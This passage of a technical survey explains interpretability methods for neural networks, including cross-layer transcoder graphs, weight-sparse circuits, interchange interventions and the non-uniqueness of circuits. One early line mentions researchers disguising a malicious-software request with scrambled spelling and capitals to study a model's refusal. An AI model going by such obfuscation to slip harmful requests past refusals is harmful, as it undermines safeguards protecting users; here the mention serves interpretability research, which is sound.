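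A graph built with frozen attention doesn't show why the model attended where it did. For example, when an induction head completes a repeated "Aunt Sally", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the answer, but not that the head found it by matching the current "Aunt" to the earlier one. Ameisen and colleagues found the same gap on multiple-choice questions, where the graph linked the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but didn't show how the model had identified the correct option.

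Error terms leave a different kind of gap, because nothing in the graph shows where they come from. When researchers disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. As in Friedman and colleagues' experiments, the stand-in was least informative on an unusual input.

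### Does the replacement respond to changes as the original does?

Since the local model matches the original's output by construction, Ameisen and colleagues also compared how the two respond to changes. Their main measurements test different claims:

| Comparison with the original | Result | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable next token, full replacement model | Same on 50% of test prompts | Behaviour |
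| Feed-forward outputs, research model | 11.5% average error | Intermediate values |
| Graph's prediction of how ablating one feature affects another | Rank correlation of 0.72 | Mechanism |
| Direction of a perturbation's effect one layer later, local replacement model | Cosine similarity of about 0.8 | Mechanism |

The 0.72 is an average over 20 prompts and is good evidence that the graphs rank influences roughly correctly, but part of the agreement may be automatic. With attention frozen, an intervention is almost certain to confirm a direct link between two features, because the same fixed weights determine both the prediction and the result. Interventions therefore mainly test the graphs' predictions about effects that pass through other features.

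The last comparison is less encouraging beyond the first layer, because differences between the two models grew with each layer after the perturbation and predictions of effects many layers later were much worse. In their case studies, the researchers usually changed several related features together, tried a range of layers and used the one with the largest effect. These choices make it easier to confirm a proposed mechanism, so a confirmed case study is weaker evidence than if they had fixed the layer in advance.

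Interventions can also miss real mechanisms. According to *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), ablating most cross-layer features one at a time has no effect because other features supply the same information. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had any effect when removed alone. Backup heads cause the same difficulty in indirect object identification.

Other common scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than error terms. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of 0.95 for transcoders trained on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the answer runs from the prompt through features, and the completeness score gives partial credit for incomplete paths. Both scores describe the replacement model, so a high score doesn't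 show that the original model computes its answer in the same way.

### A perfect reconstruction that skips a step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a research post on LessWrong, gives an example in which every output matches and the mechanism is wrong. The researchers set the weights of a two-layer network by hand to decide whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. Each input is 1 or −1. The first layer computes

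e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second layer combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, then e and g are 1, f and h are 0, and i is 1, which means "true".

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly, but its second-layer features were never active. Four of its first-layer features each detected one of the four combinations for which the answer is true, and output the final answer directly. The resulting graph shows a lookup table, although the network computes the answer in two steps.

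An intervention would distinguish the two. Setting e to 0 after the first layer changes the network's answer to 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. The transcoder has already written the answer from the inputs, so it still gives 1, as long as its second-layer features stay inactive. A transcoder trained separately for each layer can't take this shortcut, because only second-layer features can produce the second layer's output.

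The penalty on feature activity encourages the shortcut because an active feature can write to more layers with only a small increase in the penalty. The penalty depends on the length of all the vectors a feature writes, joined end to end into one long vector. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 at each of four layers, the joined vector has a length of only 2. Activating a new feature in each layer would usually increase the penalty more.

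Ameisen and colleagues had already recognised the risk. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer show a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduces to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it hides a loop that the original model may contain, in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other.

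Evidence that this happens in real language models is indirect, because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2 small, the LessWrong researchers found that cross-layer transcoders often activated over three times as many features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders activated similar numbers across layers. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contributions to the answer came from the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder. Both findings fit the shortcut explanation.

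A commenter on the post argues that a wrong mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new data. The researchers reply that matching predictions don't guarantee a matching procedure. Tests on shifted data could be enough for someone who only wants to predict failures, but finding out whether a model really carries out its intermediate steps also requires interventions.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) questions whether a stand-in is needed. It evaluates small circuits in the original model by ablating everything outside them. Ameisen and colleagues had also built graphs from neurons, ignoring weakly active ones, and found that transcoders did better on their measures of interpretability and completeness. A neuron circuit may be harder to read, but it avoids the errors a stand-in makes when imitating the original model.

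### Training a readable network from scratch

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained networks at OpenAI to be easier to interpret from the start. They trained the networks on Python code and, after every step, kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily share a concept with many other neurons.

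They tested the networks on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything outside it was ablated. For the same task performance, these circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits from a dense network that predicted code equally well. Ablating the circuits severely damaged performance, which showed that the networks depended on them for the tasks.

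The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines whether the closing mark is single or double.

A second circuit determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and produces two closing brackets if the average exceeds a threshold. With an illustrative threshold of 0.15, a nested list with two open brackets in ten tokens averages 0.2 and correctly gets two closing brackets. If the list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the list wrongly gets one. A flat list with one open bracket in ten tokens averages 0.1 and correctly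 gets one. Adding a five-token comment containing two unmatched open brackets raises the average to 3/15, or 0.2, and the list wrongly gets two.

Gao and colleagues produced both errors in the complete sparse network. This is strong evidence for the averaging mechanism, because a network that tracked open brackets would make neither error. They also found that long lists caused errors in dense networks of similar ability. The dense networks may therefore use a similar average, though the shared error alone doesn't establish how they compute their answers.

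### From the pruned circuit to the dense network

A pruned circuit is itself a stand-in for the sparse network. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicated the main results and then tested whether the search procedure could produce circuits that the network doesn't use. The procedure produced circuits that performed well even on a nonsense task, much as a flexible probe can learn random labels. Some circuits also lacked attention patterns that were important in the full network, used nodes for different purposes than the network does, or behaved very differently from it on inputs slightly outside the pruning data. A small circuit with low error is therefore weak evidence of the network's mechanism unless it passes further tests, as the bracket circuit did.

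A circuit can also be sufficient to produce an answer without being the only part of the model that supports it. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) examines circuits for 16 short story prompts in another sparse model. Each circuit had 20 neurons, and on average the circuits reproduced the probability of the right word almost exactly. Ablating them typically cut that probability to 12% of its original value. In one test, ablating 11 random neurons left it almost unchanged. For five of the 16 prompts, more than 20% of the original probability remained after the circuit was ablated, so other neurons must have supported the same answer.

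*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse networks have an interpretable role, a far larger fraction than in Pythia-70m, the dense control network. This supports the claim that sparse networks are more readable, but does not show whether dense networks work in the same way.

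Gao and colleagues trained a sparse network alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" between them. Before each attention and feed-forward layer, one map converts the dense network's activations into sparse ones, and another converts sparse activations into dense ones. The researchers also ran mixed versions, in which the calculation starts in one network and finishes in the other, and trained these to match the dense network's output.

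Gao and colleagues then changed a node in the sparse network that distinguished single from double quotation marks, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense network. The dense network became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These interventions show that the dense network uses information corresponding to the sparse nodes, but not that it computes that information through the same steps. Showing that would require matching changes at several points along the circuit. The researchers call the results preliminary.

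The approach also takes a lot of computation, because sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense ones of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping sparse networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They suggest training bridged networks only on narrow but important behaviours, such as deception or refusal, instead of on everything a large model does.

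## Matching a candidate algorithm to internal states by intervention

Gao and colleagues made matching interventions in a readable sparse network and a dense one. The same method works when the readable system is an algorithm written by a person. Researchers change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network's activations, and compare the two outputs. This tests the causal claim that the network uses the same intermediate values as the algorithm.

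This test is based on the theory of causal abstraction. An alignment map translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, and the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if interventions have the same effects in both under that map. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), this condition means that changing the network and then translating the result should give the same outcome as translating first and then making the corresponding change in the algorithm.

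### One swap, two predictions

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a task from psychology in which the network receives four objects and has to evaluate (x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4). The answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, so A A B B and A B C D are True, while A B C C is False.

Several algorithms solve this perfectly. The left-equality algorithm stores whether the first two objects are equal and computes the rest in one step. The first-object algorithm stores only the identity of x1 and makes every comparison in the last step. The both-equalities algorithm stores whether the objects in each pair are equal and then compares the two results.

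Interchange interventions can distinguish these algorithms. The base is the input that the network runs on, and the source is the input that supplies the replacement activations. Suppose the base is A A B B and the source is C C D E. If the replaced activations store whether the first pair is equal, the swap leaves that value unchanged and the network still answers True. If they store the first object, C replaces A. The first pair is then C and A, which differ, while the second pair still matches, so the answer becomes False.

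| Base | Source | Left-equality prediction | First-object prediction | Prediction if the activations do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A A B B | C C D E | True | False | True |
| A B D D | A A E F | True | False | False |
| A A B B | C D E E | False | False | True |

No single swap here is enough, because the one in the top row can't distinguish left equality from activations that have no effect, and the one in the bottom row can't distinguish the two algorithms. Researchers therefore run many swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the proportion of swaps in which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

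### Searching for the directions to swap

A variable need not have neurons of its own. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that should output "true" only if its inputs p and q are both 1:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q
h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q
output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, where a positive number means "true"

The candidate algorithm stores p and q separately and then combines them. In the base input, p = 0 and q = 1, while in the source input both are 1. Copying the stored p from the source into the base should change the answer to "true". But copying h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is still "false", because the weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron contains a mixture of p and q. Rotating the activations back separates p and q into their own coordinates, and copying the p coordinate then gives 0.08, or "true".

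Distributed alignment search (DAS) searches for such a rotation by gradient descent while keeping the network's weights fixed. For each swap, it rotates the base and source activations, copies a chosen group of coordinates from the source into the base, rotates the result back and lets the network finish running. It then adjusts the rotation to make the network more likely to produce the output the algorithm predicts. Because DAS optimizes the map for the same test that the IIA measures, part of a high score may come from the search itself.

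Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a three-layer network that had learned the equality task. With 16 neurons per layer, the both-equalities algorithm reached an IIA of 100% in the first layer but only 57% in the second and 50% in the third. The first-object algorithm stayed near 50%, about chance, in every layer. Without a rotation, the best groups of neurons that a search found gave the both-equalities algorithm an IIA of only 60%. These scores come from the swaps used to train the map, so they are less convincing than scores on new swaps would be, but the map was trained the same way for every algorithm.

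Their second experiment shows that even a perfect score can mislead. They studied BERT, an older language model, after further training to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differ in one word. For example, "talking to someone in a taxi" implies "talking to someone in a car". A candidate algorithm with a variable for whether the first word implies the second scored 100%. But the researchers could split the activations aligned with that variable almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity. Swapping these activations copied both words, and therefore the relation between them, so the swap had the predicted effect even though the network had apparently not yet computed the relation. The same test on the equality network showed that the activations for left equality did not contain the first object's identity (an IIA of about 51%).

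### Four candidates for a price check

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, extended DAS so that it also learns how many coordinates each variable needs, and applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt asked the model to say yes only if an item's price lay between two amounts. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues wrote down four algorithms that always give the right answer:

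- check whether the price is above the lower limit, then do the rest in one step
- check each limit separately, then combine the results
- compute the midpoint of the range, then check whether the price is close enough to it
- store the range as a single item, then check whether the price is in it

The following swap would separate them. Suppose the base question is whether $1.00 is between $2.00 and $6.00, and the source question is whether $9.00 is between $3.00 and $8.00. The answer to both is no. In the source, however, the price is above the lower limit. If we copy that fact into the base, the price counts as above the lower limit, and it is already below the upper one, so the answer should become yes. Under the midpoint algorithm, we would copy the source's midpoint, $5.50, which is $4.50 from the base price and too far away for a range $4.00 wide. Under the range algorithm, we would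 copy the range $3.00 to $8.00, which doesn't include $1.00. Both of these algorithms therefore predict that the answer stays no.

| Algorithm | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 90% | about 50% |
| Both limits | 86% | about 50% |
| Midpoint | 70% | about 60% |
| Whole range | 72% | about 60% |

The midpoint algorithm's 70% is only weak support because, as the last column shows, it is about ten points above what a random rotation achieves, compared with 40 for the lower-limit algorithm. The two successful algorithms are compatible, since a network that checks both limits also checks the lower one. Wu and colleagues note that even an IIA of 100% would identify a correct causal structure but perhaps not the only one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) finds many such alignments by enumerating them in small networks. A low score doesn't prove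 that an algorithm is absent, because the search might have missed it or the network might store the variable in a way that no rotation can isolate.

They also tested whether the alignments carried over to new prompts. A map trained with the range $5.49 to $8.49 had an IIA of 94% on that range and 95% on the range $2.51 to $5.51. A map for both limits still reached 83% when irrelevant text preceded the instruction, or when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". The result with different answer words is particularly useful evidence, because a map that had only learned to push the model towards "yes" would probably have failed.

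### How a flexible map can make any algorithm fit

The definition of causal abstraction allows maps that are less restrictive than rotations. Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate what can happen with such maps using a circuit that solves the equality task with two internal values. One records whether the left pair is equal, but no later step uses it. The other is the final answer, which is computed in one step from all four objects and then copied to the output.

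This circuit doesn't appear to compare two stored equalities. But we can define "the right pair is equal" to mean that the two internal values agree, which is correct for every input. For A A B B, the internal values are "equal" and "True", which agree, and the right pair is equal. Suppose we now copy left equality from C D E E, where the left pair differs. The algorithm's variables become "left different, right equal". Translating this back requires two internal values that agree, so the map sets the answer to False. The circuit then outputs False, as the both-equalities algorithm predicts. The same works for every other swap, because the map gets the right output by rewriting the stored answer.

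No linear map of these two values could do this. Changing the left pair from equal to different must turn True into False if the right pair is equal, but False into True if the right pair is different. A linear map always shifts the answer by the same amount for the same change, so it can't do both.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that a suitable map exists for any algorithm that solves the task, under five assumptions:

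- The possible inputs can form a list, even an infinite one, as texts can.
- No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would make the rest of the network produce it.
- The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable can have a neuron of its own, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron left over in every layer.
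- The network solves the task on every input.

These requirements are fairly weak. The paper shows, for instance, that transformers with random weights almost certainly lose no information if their numbers have unlimited precision. The assumption about outputs can fail in theory, though it seems to hold for language models in practice.

The proof is similar to the circuit example. Because each set of activations belongs to only one input, an unrestricted map can identify the input, run the candidate algorithm on it, and write the result into one coordinate. The other coordinates preserve everything needed to continue. After a swap, the coordinates often form a combination that no ordinary input produces. The map can translate such a combination into any activations, including ones that make the network give the predicted output, so the candidate algorithm describes the map rather than the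 network.

### Untrained networks that pass the test

The theorem shows that a map exists, but not that it can be found from a limited number of examples. The researchers therefore tried to learn such maps by replacing the rotation with a reversible neural network, which can apply complicated non-linear transformations and undo them. They then measured the IIA on swaps they had not used for training.

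In the equality task, rotations reproduced the earlier pattern, with much lower scores in the third layer than in the first. With the non-linear map, the both-equalities and left-equality algorithms had nearly perfect IIA in all three layers. The difference between layers therefore depends on the assumption that the network stores variables linearly. The third layer still contains enough information for the non-linear map to recover the two equalities, so the low scores with rotations do not show that this information is gone.

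The non-linear map also reached over 80% on the first layer of an untrained network. But the first-object algorithm stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. The researchers suspect that their map was too small for this algorithm, since further experiments suggested that the activations still contained the first object's identity.

They then studied indirect object identification in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their candidate algorithm is simpler than the three-step one Wang and colleagues proposed for GPT-2 small. It has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB (as in "Juana and Kristi … Juana gave it to") or ABBA ("Juana and Kristi … Kristi gave it to"). The algorithm answers with the second name for ABAB and the first for ABBA, so swapping the variable's value between the two kinds of sentence should reverse the answer.

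The two smallest models, with 31 million and 70 million parameters, never learned this task, yet the algorithm aligned perfectly with untrained models of every size. After training, the alignment was worse in those two, perhaps because training had made their activations less varied and the information in them harder for the map to use.

The complexity of the map greatly affected interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn the task at about step 3,000 of training. An eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA at every stage, even before training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only as training progressed. The linear map's IIA roughly tracked the model's accuracy and was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model.

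The theorem doesn't cover the untrained models, because they don't solve the task. The results for those models are purely experimental. A plausible explanation is that an untrained transformer preserves the information in its input and its later layers will produce either name if given suitable activations, so the map can do the rest of the computation.

These experiments show why the test needs an untrained network, to reveal when the map is too powerful, and a limit on the map, so that the untrained network can fail. With the eight-layer map, trained and untrained models both pass, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and a perfect IIA gives no information about what training produced. With the linear map, only the fully trained model comes close to passing, so the result is informative. Control tasks serve a similar purpose for probes.

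The untrained control is still needed when the map is limited to rotations. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on random networks and found that the IIA rose above chance when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, because a larger layer contains more random structure to search through. In an untrained version of the language model underlying Alpaca, Wu and colleagues found alignments with an IIA of up to 69%, close to the 66% that always giving the most frequent answer would score. They could also find directions that shifted the model towards "dog" and "give" instead of "yes" and "no". The alignment fell to 0% on new prompts and on a second untrained network with different random weights.

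Comparing a trained network with an untrained one can't rule out the possibility that the trained network solves the task by an algorithm other than the candidate. The theorem implies that such a network also passes the intervention test if the map is unrestricted.

### Requiring linear maps

The most common response is to allow only linear maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard list studies that used linear maps to find variables in tasks from arithmetic to syntax, and they know of no variable in a pretrained large language model stored non-linearly. But small recurrent networks store some sequences non-linearly, with a vector's direction giving a symbol and its length giving the symbol's position. A linear test would miss variables like these. It also can't provide independent evidence that networks store variables linearly, since it assumes that they do.

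Linear maps can mislead too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, summarise a dispute that began with Makelov and colleagues (2024). The problem involves two directions in the activations. Activations vary along the first direction between inputs, but this variation doesn't affect later layers. The second direction is dormant, meaning activations hardly vary along it between ordinary inputs, although later layers would respond if they did.

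Suppose the ignored coordinate is −2 for some inputs and 2 for others, while the dormant coordinate is always −1 and would reverse the output if it became positive. DAS can swap values along the diagonal between the two coordinates. Swapping from a run where the ignored coordinate is 2 into one where it is −2 adds 2 to both coordinates, so the dormant one goes from −1 to 1 and the output reverses. In ordinary runs, the difference between the inputs never reaches the output through either coordinate, but the intervention makes it seem that the network uses that difference.

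Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion, because the swap depends on a direction that later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such a swap can still be faithful. A network might store a variable along the diagonal even though the next layer reads only one of the two coordinates. Swapping that variable would then partly change a direction the next layer ignores, but it would still change what the network uses. They also argued that the illusions might come from particular ways of evaluating interventions. Geiger was an author of both papers.

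The reply shows that an ignored component isn't enough to prove an illusion, but the problem remains because the two cases differ even without an intervention. If the network really stores the variable along the diagonal, the coordinate that later layers use varies with the variable on unmodified inputs, whereas in the dormant case it doesn't. A researcher can check this by recording both coordinates on those inputs.

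Sutter and colleagues extend the argument to directions that are active in ordinary use. Pythia-1b makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, as in "the keys … are". Its activations also distinguish masculine from feminine subjects, which is irrelevant to verb number. They tested an absurd algorithm that gives masculine subjects a singular verb and feminine subjects a plural one ("the woman next to the counter are"). Swaps under a rotation followed by a linear map of just two coordinates strongly shifted the model towards this algorithm's predictions. They call the result a parasite feature, because the map connects a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output.

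Unlike that algorithm, the other example is one that researchers had seriously proposed. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a 1 from the ones column to the tens. If Llama-3.1-8B stores whether to carry, then replacing that variable with its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work had failed to find the variable with a rotation, but interventions using the slightly more flexible map produced the predicted answers.

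Sutter and colleagues then moved activations to many points in the map's two dimensions and recorded how the output changed at each. Sums with and without a carry differed along one direction, but the answer changed by 10 when activations moved at right angles to it. For a variable that the model does use, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, ordinary inputs already lay in the regions that produced the matching verb. Removing the two dimensions from the addition model lowered its accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. This doesn't prove that the dimensions are unused, because other parts of the model might have compensated for the loss. The map could also link the same carry signal to changes other than 10, which ordinary addition never needs.

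An invertible linear map can provably create a parasite feature whenever a steering direction exists and the inputs form two groups that are tight and far enough apart along one direction. Under stricter conditions, a rotation can too. Rotations were less successful at this than the more flexible map in both experiments, so restricting the map to rotations reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

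### Generalisation, complexity and explanation

Another response is to require that a map work on inputs unlike those used to train it. The non-linear maps for indirect object identification passed on new sentences with familiar names, but their IIA was low when the training and test sentences had no names in common, so it matters how different the test inputs are. Wu and colleagues' new prompts are a good example because they changed both the prices and the answer words. But a parasite feature might pass this test too, because a direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects is likely to do so for new nouns.

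*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* also considers reporting the IIA for maps of different complexity, as some researchers do for probes. This would have revealed the large difference between the linear and eight-layer maps in untrained Pythia models, but it doesn't determine how much complexity is acceptable. The researchers find it intuitive that the linear map gives the correct result for Pythia, since its IIA rises with the model's accuracy, but they say they can't justify this formally. Even the linear map's IIA sometimes exceeds the model's accuracy, which suggests that the map may be learning part of the task itself. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* cites the theorem as a reason for caution about what a successful alignment shows. It also describes a map that lets researchers compare the size of its edits with the size of the changes from ordinary swaps.

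Geiger, Harding and Icard largely accept the theorem's conclusion. They define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps, so if every map is permitted, a network implements every algorithm the theorem covers. They consider this harmless because a true claim about implementation need not be a good explanation. Some philosophers would instead count an activation as a variable only if it represents the right content for independent reasons. Geiger, Harding and Icard are cautious about this requirement because they think an activation's content depends partly on its causal role, which the alignment map helps to define.

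They also point out that the maps in the theorem are hard to find. Their claim that reversible networks could not learn these maps holds for the first-object algorithm but is too strong in general, because the same kind of map succeeded with the other two algorithms in the equality task and with every Pythia model before training.

Their main proposal is to judge an explanation by what it predicts. If a network solves the equality task for shapes by storing "same" and "different", it should also solve the task for arrows once it can tell arrows apart. An alignment that depends on an elaborate map gives no reason to expect this, because the map may not correspond to anything the network does with a new input. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used variables located with linear maps to help predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task, such as the price question with amounts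 in Turkish lira.

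## Counting the circuits that explain the same behaviour

In an alignment search, researchers start with a candidate algorithm and look for it in the network, whereas in circuit research they usually first find the part of the network that produces a behaviour, then interpret it. The usual test of a circuit is whether it reproduces the behaviour when everything else in the network is ablated. Many circuits in one network can pass this test, and it isn't obvious whether they amount to different explanations.

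Wang and colleagues judged their 26-head circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small by three criteria. A faithful circuit performs the task about as well as the whole model. A complete circuit also responds as the model does when researchers knock out the same heads in both, so it must include the backup heads. In a minimal circuit, removing any head changes the score, at least when certain others have also been removed. The circuit scored 0.2 for faithfulness, where 0 is a perfect match. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, point out that it is impossible to tell whether 0.2 is good without knowing how other circuits score.

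### Random circuits as a baseline

Shi and colleagues made that comparison for published circuits. Besides indirect object identification, they tested the greater-than circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. They also tested two circuits from very small transformers, one for induction and one for predicting the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. Two other circuits came from networks whose weights were set by a compiler to implement an algorithm.

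They treated a circuit as a set of connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers. To build a random one, they followed random paths from the input to the output until they had collected a chosen number of connections. The scores of 100 such circuits formed the reference distribution. The null hypothesis was that the published circuit is more faithful than a random one less than 90% of the time, and the test statistic was the number of random circuits it beat. If the true rate were exactly 90%, this number would follow a binomial distribution:

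P(k or more wins) = the sum, for j from k to 100, of C(100, j) · 0.9ʲ · 0.1¹⁰⁰⁻ʲ

Here C(100, j) is the number of ways to choose j circuits out of 100. The probability is 0.058 for 95 wins, which is above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and 0.024 for 96 wins. A circuit therefore has to beat at least 96 of the 100 for the researcher to reject the null hypothesis.

The test gets harder for a published circuit to pass as the random circuits get larger, because a large enough random circuit will probably contain the published one. The circuits for indirect object identification and greater-than did significantly better than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. The other two did better than random circuits with 30%. These results make it very unlikely that the published circuits perform well by chance. But a random circuit can fail because it lacks one essential connection, so doing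 better than random circuits doesn't show that a second well-chosen circuit would do worse.

Three stricter tests compare the circuits with an ideal. In the first, the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half of the inputs. In the second, the scores of the rest of the model, with the circuit removed, should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores. In the third, removing any connection from the circuit should have a larger effect than removing one added at random.

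| Circuit | Performs like the model | Leaves nothing behind | Has no spare connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled networks | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The indirect object identification circuit outscored the model on 24% of inputs, and the other three circuits from trained networks did so on 3% to 10%. About 20% of the connections in the indirect object identification circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, could be removed with little loss of faithfulness. The entry for Python documentation is unclear because the paper's main text lists that circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of its connections stood out from the random ones. A circuit passes the tests in the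 first two columns when they find no problem, which can also happen when there are too few data, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real difference.

They also found a problem with judging a circuit by the damage its removal causes. They ablated parts of GPT-2 small by replacing their activations with those from a sentence with different names or dates. On both tasks, ablating the whole model harmed performance less than ablating only the circuit. They attribute this to artefacts of the test data.

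A circuit can also do well on such tests without being specific to its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components recur across examples of a task, but that the circuits for unrelated tasks consist largely of the same feed-forward layers. Circuits made of single neurons differ between tasks, but they also vary between examples of the same task.

### Every circuit in a small network

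*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examines whether explanations of a network's behaviour are identifiable, meaning that only one explanation satisfies the criteria in use. It counts the good circuits in networks small enough to search exhaustively. The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1.

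The researchers listed every circuit in this network, ran each one on its own, and kept those with perfect accuracy. For each of these, they listed every way consistent with the activations to interpret its neurons as logic gates. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or more than 45,000 explanations in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and trying every way of assigning their intermediate values to groups of neurons. Even after discarding mappings that only extended another mapping, they found 159 with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and both algorithms had perfect mappings. These mappings were far simpler than the unrestricted ones that can make any algorithm fit, so restricting the mapping doesn't guarantee a unique explanation.

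A circuit from another network of the same size shows where the different interpretations come from. Two neurons in its second hidden layer, which we can call P and Q, feed the output. The thresholds listed in the paper imply these ranges:

| Inputs that are 1 | Activation of P | Activation of Q |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.151 to 0.397 | 0.777 to 0.987 |
| One | Below 0.151 | Above 0.987 |
| Both | Above 0.397 | Below 0.777 |

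If we count P as "yes" above 0.151, P means "the inputs match", and the output just negates P. If we count Q as "yes" above 0.987, Q means "exactly one input is 1", and the output just copies Q. Both interpretations are correct for every input.

Even if we accept both meanings, the output gate could be "not P", "Q", "Q and not P" or "if P then Q". P and Q always have opposite values on real inputs, so all four gates give the same output. An intervention could distinguish them. For example, if we set both neurons to "yes", "not P" gives 0 and "Q" gives 1. The count of 535.8 therefore includes interpretations that a further experiment could eliminate. This objection doesn't apply to the 159 mappings, which had already passed interchange interventions.

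Some of the algorithms are also very similar. The researchers listed 56 formulas for XOR, and four of them had perfect mappings in this second network. Two of the four are:

(not (A and B)) and (A or B)

not ((A and B) or (not (A or B)))

The first formula checks that the inputs are not both 1 and that at least one of them is. The second checks whether they are both 1 or both 0, then reverses the result. Each value that one formula stores is the opposite of a value that the other stores, so we could reasonably call them one algorithm written in two ways.

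The researchers then trained many networks of different widths on various logic gates. As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping. The circuit counts are underestimates because the researchers had to skip the larger circuits. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the counts, but only up to four gates. This fits the idea that spare capacity creates some of the alternative explanations.

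They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last part, with layers of three, three, three and one neurons, contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced its output. If the earlier part contains any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. The researchers take this as a sign that the problem doesn't disappear in larger networks, but the evidence is weak because the part they searched was as tiny as the other networks.

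### Whether the alternatives matter

These results come from networks with a handful of neurons, which are very different from language models. The researchers acknowledge this, but reply that anyone who expects the problem to vanish in larger models needs to show why. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the problem to persist. It proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour, because the number of possible circuits grows so fast that some must produce nearly the same output.

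Suppose four components add 5, 4, 3 and 2 to the right answer's lead over its rivals. The first and last add up to 7, and so do the middle two. If a total of 6 is enough for the model to answer correctly, each pair is a sufficient circuit, and the two circuits share no components. But the intact model uses all four components, so it would be odd to say it has two mechanisms. Researchers can therefore find multiple circuits because of how they divide a single mechanism.

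*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds alternative circuits in real models more often when the model's confidence in its answer is low. The severity of the problem may therefore depend on the prompt as well as the size of the model.

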